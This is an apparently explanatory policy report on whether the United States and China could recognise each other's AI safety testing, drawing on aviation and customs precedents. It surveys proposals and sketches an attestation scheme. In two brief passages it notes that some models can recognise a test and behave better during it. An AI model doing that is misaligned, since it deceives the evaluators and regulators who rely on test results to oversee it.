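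Recognition has been lopsided. China has accepted hundreds of Boeing aircraft because its airlines needed them. The FAA has certified the Y-12, a small Chinese turboprop, and accepts some Chinese parts, but it has not certified a Chinese-designed airliner. Aviation is good evidence that China will rely on American supervision when it has something to gain, but it is rather weak evidence that the United States will rely on Chinese supervision of a complicated product.

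Both sides have still learned a lot about each other. The FAA learned enough to list the specific rules on which it needed more evidence of Chinese competence, and the CAAC saw from the inside how the FAA delegates work to Boeing. The two agencies learn much less about aircraft that nobody plans to export, because they normally validate a product only when there is evidence of a market for it.

### Trusted traders

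China and the EU have a simpler arrangement in customs. Each certifies companies, known as authorised economic operators, that keep good records and secure their cargo, and gives them faster clearance. Under an agreement signed in 2014 and in force since November 2015, each also gives some of these benefits to companies the other has certified. Before signing, officials compared their rules and visited companies together to see how the other side's auditors worked.

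Those visits let each customs service gather evidence about the other's methods without inspecting every certified company. The risk was also smaller than in aviation, because customs officers can still open any suspicious container and a mistake in certifying one exporter is unlikely to kill hundreds of people.

### How AI testing compares

AI testing has some of what aviation regulators had to work with, but not much of it.

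| Condition | Aviation | AI testing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | ICAO minimums and very similar national rules | General management standards, but no agreed test for dangerous capabilities |
| Measurable tests | Physical tests with defined limits | Many scores, few agreed pass marks |
| Joint work | Technical cooperation since 1986 | Government talks since 2024, with no public joint test |
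| Trade interest | Both countries want to sell aircraft or parts | Some for hosted services, little for open-weight models |
| Home approval | Type certificates in both countries | The generative AI filing in China, no general federal equivalent in the United States |
| Stable product | Every design change gets a classification | Frequent updates, often with no new review |

Measurement is probably the most advanced of these. The American and British testing centres have already examined a Chinese model together, and Chinese testers could run the same tasks on the same open weights and compare results. The two sides would still have to agree on what score is too dangerous. Unlike aircraft, some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, and testers would have to account for this.

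Chinese AI developers have less commercial reason than aircraft makers to accept foreign review. An airline can't fly an aircraft that its regulator has not approved, so Comac needs approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to sell to European airlines. But a Chinese AI developer can publish its model's weights and reach American users the same day. It has little reason to undergo a foreign review unless it wants to sell a hosted service to banks, hospitals or governments that require one.

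Joint work would take the longest to build, but it could begin before the other conditions are met. In shadow certification, the FAA watches a foreign regulator's officials at work to find out whether it can make an agreement with that regulator, without promising to accept their findings. American testers could in principle watch a Chinese institute test a model on the same terms, and Chinese testers could watch CAISI.

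## Mutual recognition of AI regulation as a source of information

American and Chinese aviation officials learned a lot about each other's work because they planned to rely on it. A few writers have proposed that AI regulators do something similar. Several American specialists want the two governments only to exchange information, without accepting each other's test results.

### Who proposes recognition

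*Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (Xiao, 2026) makes the most direct call for mutual recognition. Writing in the state magazine Beijing Review, Xiao Junyong, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, says China and the United States should pursue "mutual recognition of standards, ethical and regulatory frameworks, and risk assessment". The article covers the idea in one sentence and describes no mechanism. That sentence could be calling for recognition itself or for regular talks about it.

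The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a fuller plan in Venice in September 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on each country to give a domestic authority responsibility for AI safety. These authorities would jointly commit to registering models, requiring disclosures and reporting incidents. The statement doesn't specify how much of its register one authority would show another, so they might exchange a lot of information or very little. Developers of the most capable models would also have to give their own authority a convincing quantitative argument that a model was safe. National requirements might differ, but the scientists wanted states to work towards recognising each other's.

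*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify whole countries. It would check whether a country had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them, while the country's own regulator supervised the companies. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A country might have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Enforcement would then be the default, and politicians would have to act to stop it.

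This scheme could require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that many. But the home regulator would issue the licence, so a foreign government would learn mainly that the organisation trusted Chinese supervision. Trager and colleagues expect that some governments would want more than this and would assess other countries themselves, as the FAA does with foreign aviation authorities.

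*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University study, lists reciprocity among the legal tools for making different countries' AI rules work together. It covers China, Britain, South Korea and Singapore but not the United States, and focuses on driverless cars, education and data flows. The Chinese AI company SenseTime funded the study.

### Who proposes only exchange

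Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would share information about new threats and ways of testing for them. He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and would treat one as a bonus. He also opposes offering China chips in return for more work on safety, because he doubts that a government can do this work well as a half-hearted concession.

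MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) are stricter in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want regular meetings between technical experts and rule out a treaty or even shared norms as a goal. If the talks later include other countries, they want the forum to stay "rigidly non-regulatory", which would exclude mutual recognition.

In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, goes further on the technical side. He proposes shared records of incidents and joint exercises in which researchers from both countries try to make advanced models misbehave. But he expects the two countries' laws to stay different and doesn't want to harmonise them.

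At a Brookings event in October 2026, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents instead of negotiating what each side must disclose. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a model and thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. His approach is a little closer to mutual recognition, since regulators can only accept each other's results if they share some standard.

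| Proposal | What a government would accept from abroad | What governments would exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao | Standards, regulatory frameworks and risk assessments | Views, in regular dialogues |
| IDAIS | Other countries' safety frameworks, eventually | Incident reports and perhaps model registrations |
| Trager and colleagues | An international certificate for a whole country | Evidence about national regulation, through the organisation |
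| Sheehan | Nothing | Threats, test methods and regulatory experience |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Nothing | Technical practices for a short list of risks |
| Castro | Nothing | Incident data and results of joint exercises |

Some researchers think neither approach is enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a ban on the largest training runs. Since neither trusts the other, each would have to verify compliance to its own satisfaction by tracking AI chips, monitoring their use and gathering intelligence. They concede that the political will for this doesn't exist. Attestations need much less political will, but they depend much more on the honesty of the government that signs them.

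### A minimal arrangement

None of the advocates describes how recognition between Washington and Beijing would work in practice. A small arrangement could have seven parts, several of which are already used in aviation.

The two governments would begin with a short list of risks. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest three: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the officials who would have to run the dialogue, suggests that weapons may be easier to start with than hacking. Neither government wants these weapons to spread to other groups, but hacking is a very sensitive subject because of Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure.

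They would then need test methods similar enough for a pass to mean the same thing in both countries. To test whether a model helps someone make a chemical weapon, an American tester might measure how much more it helps than an internet search, while a Chinese tester might check whether it produces forbidden text about chemicals. A model that recites a textbook could pass the American test and fail the Chinese one, and a model that gives subtle practical advice could do the reverse. The two sides would therefore have to agree on what testers compare the model with, how long they work on it and whether they can turn off its filters. Each side could still write its own questions and keep them secret.

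Testers in the developer's own country would run the tests. Trager and colleagues favour home supervision partly because foreign inspectors who understood a model well enough to judge it might also learn how to build it. Home supervision would also help with Article 36, since a Chinese company would give its data only to Chinese officials, who would decide what to send abroad.

The home regulator would then sign an attestation. A free-form letter would make it easy to leave out awkward facts, so the form should have fixed fields:

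- the developer, the model and the exact version
- the risk, and the version of the agreed method
- who ran the test, when, and for how many hours
- whether the testers had the weights or only an interface, and whether the filters were on
- the result, with "inconclusive" as an option
- the safeguards on which the result depends
- an expiry date

For an open-weight model, the regulator could add a hash, a short code computed from the model's files. Anyone who downloaded the weights could recompute the hash to check that the published model was the one tested.

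The foreign regulator could ask questions about an attestation, and the home regulator would have to answer within a fixed time or give a reason for refusing. Once or twice a year, testers from both countries would examine a model together. The foreign side should choose the model, because a host would tend to offer its best-tested one.

Finally, either government could suspend its acceptance of the other's attestations for a particular risk, laboratory or developer. This would be a threat only if acceptance brought a practical benefit, such as sparing a developer a second set of tests before it sells a hosted service abroad. China could provide this benefit by waiving part of its generative AI filing. The United States has no general test that a Chinese model must pass, so it would first have to create one, perhaps for models that government agencies buy.

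| Step | What each side learns | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| List of risks | Which dangers the other government is willing to discuss | Dangers it treats as military matters |
| Test methods | How hard the other side looks, and what result would worry it | The test questions |
| Tests at home | Nothing yet | Everything about the model |
| Attestation | That a particular version passed or failed on a given date | Transcripts, detailed scores and training methods |
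| Questions | How well the other regulator understands its own result | Whatever it refuses to answer |
| Joint tests | Whether an attested result holds up | Models that nobody selects |
| Suspension | Whether the other side fixes the problem | Perhaps the intelligence that prompted the suspension |

### What an attestation is worth

A simple calculation shows how much an attestation should change a government's beliefs. The inputs are invented because nobody has data on how such a system would perform.

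Suppose American officials give even odds that a Chinese developer tested its model properly. The Chinese regulator attests to 90% of the models that had proper tests, but also to 60% of those that did not. The chance that a model with an attestation had a proper test is then:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The attestation raises the officials' confidence only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that spot checks make the regulator more careful, so that it attests to only 20% of the badly tested models:

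(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The same piece of paper now raises confidence to 82%. The size of the effect also depends on what the officials believed beforehand.

| Confidence before | After an attestation, no spot checks | After an attestation, with spot checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 50% | 60% | 82% |
| 80% | 86% | 95% |

A regulator's refusal to attest to a model is also informative. If confidence in the model started at 50%, it would fall to 20% without spot checks and 11% with them. But if the developer never applied for an attestation, the lack of one may mean nothing.

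A few joint tests could expose a careless regulator fairly quickly. In this example, 40% of attested models had bad tests when there were no spot checks. If foreign testers picked five attested models at random and could always recognise a bad test, they would find at least one about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). But they would also find at least one about 63% of the time with the more careful regulator, because 18% of its attested models still had bad tests. Automatically suspending arrangements after one failure would therefore end most of them within a few years, including useful ones.

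Sheehan's worry about half-hearted concessions also applies here. If an attestation helps a company sell its model abroad, the company's government has a reason to sign one even if the model was badly tested, which pushes the 60% up. If a regulator attests to every model, foreign governments learn nothing from its attestations. Attestations from one regulator also all depend on that regulator's reliability, so twenty of them should reassure a foreign government less than twenty times as much as one.

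Even at 82%, the officials would know only that the test was probably done properly. A good test can still miss a danger, especially if the model detects that it is being tested.

### How far the two countries' rules overlap

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read the documents in the original languages, tagged 430 passages by risk and governance method, and graded the agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

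They found strong agreement that unreliable systems are a problem and that users need to know more about the AI they deal with. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities and on most of the tools that recognition would need, including model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits and registration. It was weak on risk assessments and on disclosing information.

"Moderate" covers some large differences. Both countries' documents called for evaluations before and after release, but the American ones focused more on weapons and hacking. One safety benchmark from CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's research institute, put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. The American documents also treated independent audits as desirable in themselves, while the Chinese ones treated outside testing more as an option for companies that couldn't do it themselves.

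The study is dated because Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and much of their American evidence comes from Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. That order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so the overlap on registration has probably shrunk. The overlap on weapons and loss of control may have grown, since China's 2025 governance framework covers both at greater length.

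Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that technical bodies discuss standards for ordinary product safety, such as reliability, and that governments handle dangerous capabilities separately. This is sensible diplomacy, but the two countries could most easily accept each other's tests of matters such as whether a customer-service chatbot gives correct answers, and foreign governments have little need for that information. They most want to know about tests in areas where the two countries' rules have the least in common.

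### What the United States could offer

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious body to sign American attestations. The Asia Society considers it the American government's largest pool of expertise in testing advanced models. But CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so it could attest only to models that developers chose to show it. It also can't license a model or stop a release.

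CAISI's political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. It published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the pause was either short or incomplete. A Chinese regulator might still wonder whether CAISI would be free to report that a favoured American company had failed.

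The June order lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday reports that participation is voluntary. According to the Asia Society, intelligence and security agencies will use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. American testers have a lot of experience with hacking, but it is one of the hardest subjects for an attestation because the United States could tell Beijing that a model had passed but couldn't disclose what the test was.

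State laws can compel companies to disclose information, as California's does with incident reports. However, the Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and the federal government is trying to weaken their AI laws. The White House's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set up a process for challenging state AI laws and tied some federal funding to compliance with its policy. In January 2026, the Justice Department created a task force solely to contest these laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. China would be unwise to base an arrangement on state rules that a court may strike down at the federal government's request.

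The newest American promises come from the accord that leading AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force behind the accord had adopted its charter. The task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December and set dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

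| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including on models that access systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord |

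An outside auditor's report would be more useful to a foreign government than a company's own account. But each company will hire its own auditor, and Reuters mentions no body that will inspect these auditors the way the PCAOB inspects accounting firms. It also does not report who will read their findings. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". If the auditors publish a common summary in 2027, CAISI could attach it to an attestation. Until then, the United States can offer a capable testing centre that cannot require anyone to use it.

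Beijing might still want the information Americans have about their own models. Most Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can already test them without permission, whereas Chinese testers can't do the same with the best American models. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. An American attestation could give China a little information about such a model without giving it access. In return, Washington would presumably want information about unreleased Chinese models.

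### Who would sign

The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The people who know how to test advanced models can rarely require anything of companies, while the officials with power over companies often can't judge the tests.

In China, the CAC can make a developer submit its public chatbot for review, but no agency is clearly in charge of evaluating the most serious risks. The nearest counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and state research institutes. CnAISDA does no testing, but some of its members do. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework in 2025 for managing frontier risks. Another, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for American officials.

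China's Foreign Ministry can negotiate an arrangement, but it can't order the CAC, the police or the economic planners to carry it out. On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks with a small staff, and several agencies are competing for control of AI testing. Senior American officials also change with each administration, so a regulator in Beijing might spend years getting to know people who then leave.

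Accounts of the 2024 meeting in Geneva differ on what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. The Asia Society describes both delegations as mostly generalists, with too few people from the bodies with expertise in advanced models. The two American leaders' jobs fit the Asia Society's account better, since one worked for the National Security Council, the other was a State Department envoy, and neither ran a testing laboratory.

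A practical attestation might carry two signatures from each country. A laboratory would sign for the test, and a regulator would confirm that the developer had given the laboratory the access it claimed. In China, these could be the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the CAC. In the United States, CAISI could sign for the test, but no agency could confirm access until Congress or the White House gave it the power to do so. The Asia Society thinks even a looser set of technical and diplomatic channels would take one to two years to emerge.

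Some of the preparation needs no agreement. American officials, including those from CAISI, have had little serious contact with Chinese AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended. The officials could start by finding out which Chinese laboratories do good work.

### Objections and replies

A CAC filing mainly involves tests for forbidden content, so the United States would learn almost nothing about weapons or loss of control by accepting one as proof of safety. This is a good argument against recognising the existing filing, but recognition could cover only the tests on the agreed list. China would then have to run some tests that its filing rules don't clearly require. If it refused, the United States would at least learn that China was unwilling to run them.

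A home regulator may also protect its own companies. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared its inspections to regular visits from an elevator company, and said that a sign announcing that the owner had inspected the elevator would be less credible. Trager and colleagues quote him in support of letting an international body monitor companies for governments that want this. Neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to accept that. The alternative is spot checks and the threat of suspension, which should reduce favouritism but are weakest for closed models, because the home government and the developer control what the inspectors see.

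The suspicion applies to both countries. American officials want the world to buy American AI, and the FAA's handling of the 737 MAX showed that a respected regulator can rely too heavily on a company it knows well.

The arrangement would exclude military models. Trager and colleagues leave them out because they expect military agreements to take longer and serious risks to appear first in civilian AI. They hope civilian rules will serve as practice for military ones. But civilian and military AI are hard to separate. The Asia Society describes Chinese military offices in several cities that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them with military users, and American intelligence agencies are closely involved in testing commercial models. An attestation about a chatbot would not cover what an army had done with a modified copy.

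Models that a developer uses only internally are a somewhat easier case, since a government could require tests of them. The Chinese filing doesn't cover them, but the American accord might, because the planned controls, as Reuters describes them, aren't limited to released models. An attestation still can't reveal a model that the home regulator doesn't know about. Governments that worry mainly about secret projects would do better with the chip tracking that Scher and colleagues propose.

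Shared tests could also help the other side build dangerous capabilities. Sheehan would share only what does much more for safety than for capability, such as a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which he would want even an adversary to use. If the details are too risky, the two sides can discuss their general approach to testing instead. The minimal arrangement follows this advice by keeping questions and transcripts at home, but testers who sit together for a week during joint tests will still learn things that aren't on the form. Chinese researchers have argued that meaningful assessment needs access to the systems, and the Asia Society warns that Washington can easily take this as a demand for American technology. Joint tests should therefore begin with older open-weight models, which both sides already have.

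The last objection is that recognition could appear to endorse Chinese censorship. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. If an American agency accepted a certificate with the CAC's stamp, Beijing could present this as approval of its whole system of AI regulation, and Chinese dissidents would have good reason to be angry. To limit the damage, the agreement could cover only named tests and declare that neither government endorses the other's rules on speech. Each American acceptance could repeat that declaration.

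Beijing could still quote the acceptance and leave out the declaration. Sheehan says many parts of Chinese regulation conflict with American values on free speech, but he thinks Americans can learn from its technical side. That position is easier to defend for an exchange of ideas than for formal recognition. Having only the Shanghai AI Laboratory sign would look better in Washington, but the laboratory cannot make a developer hand over its model.
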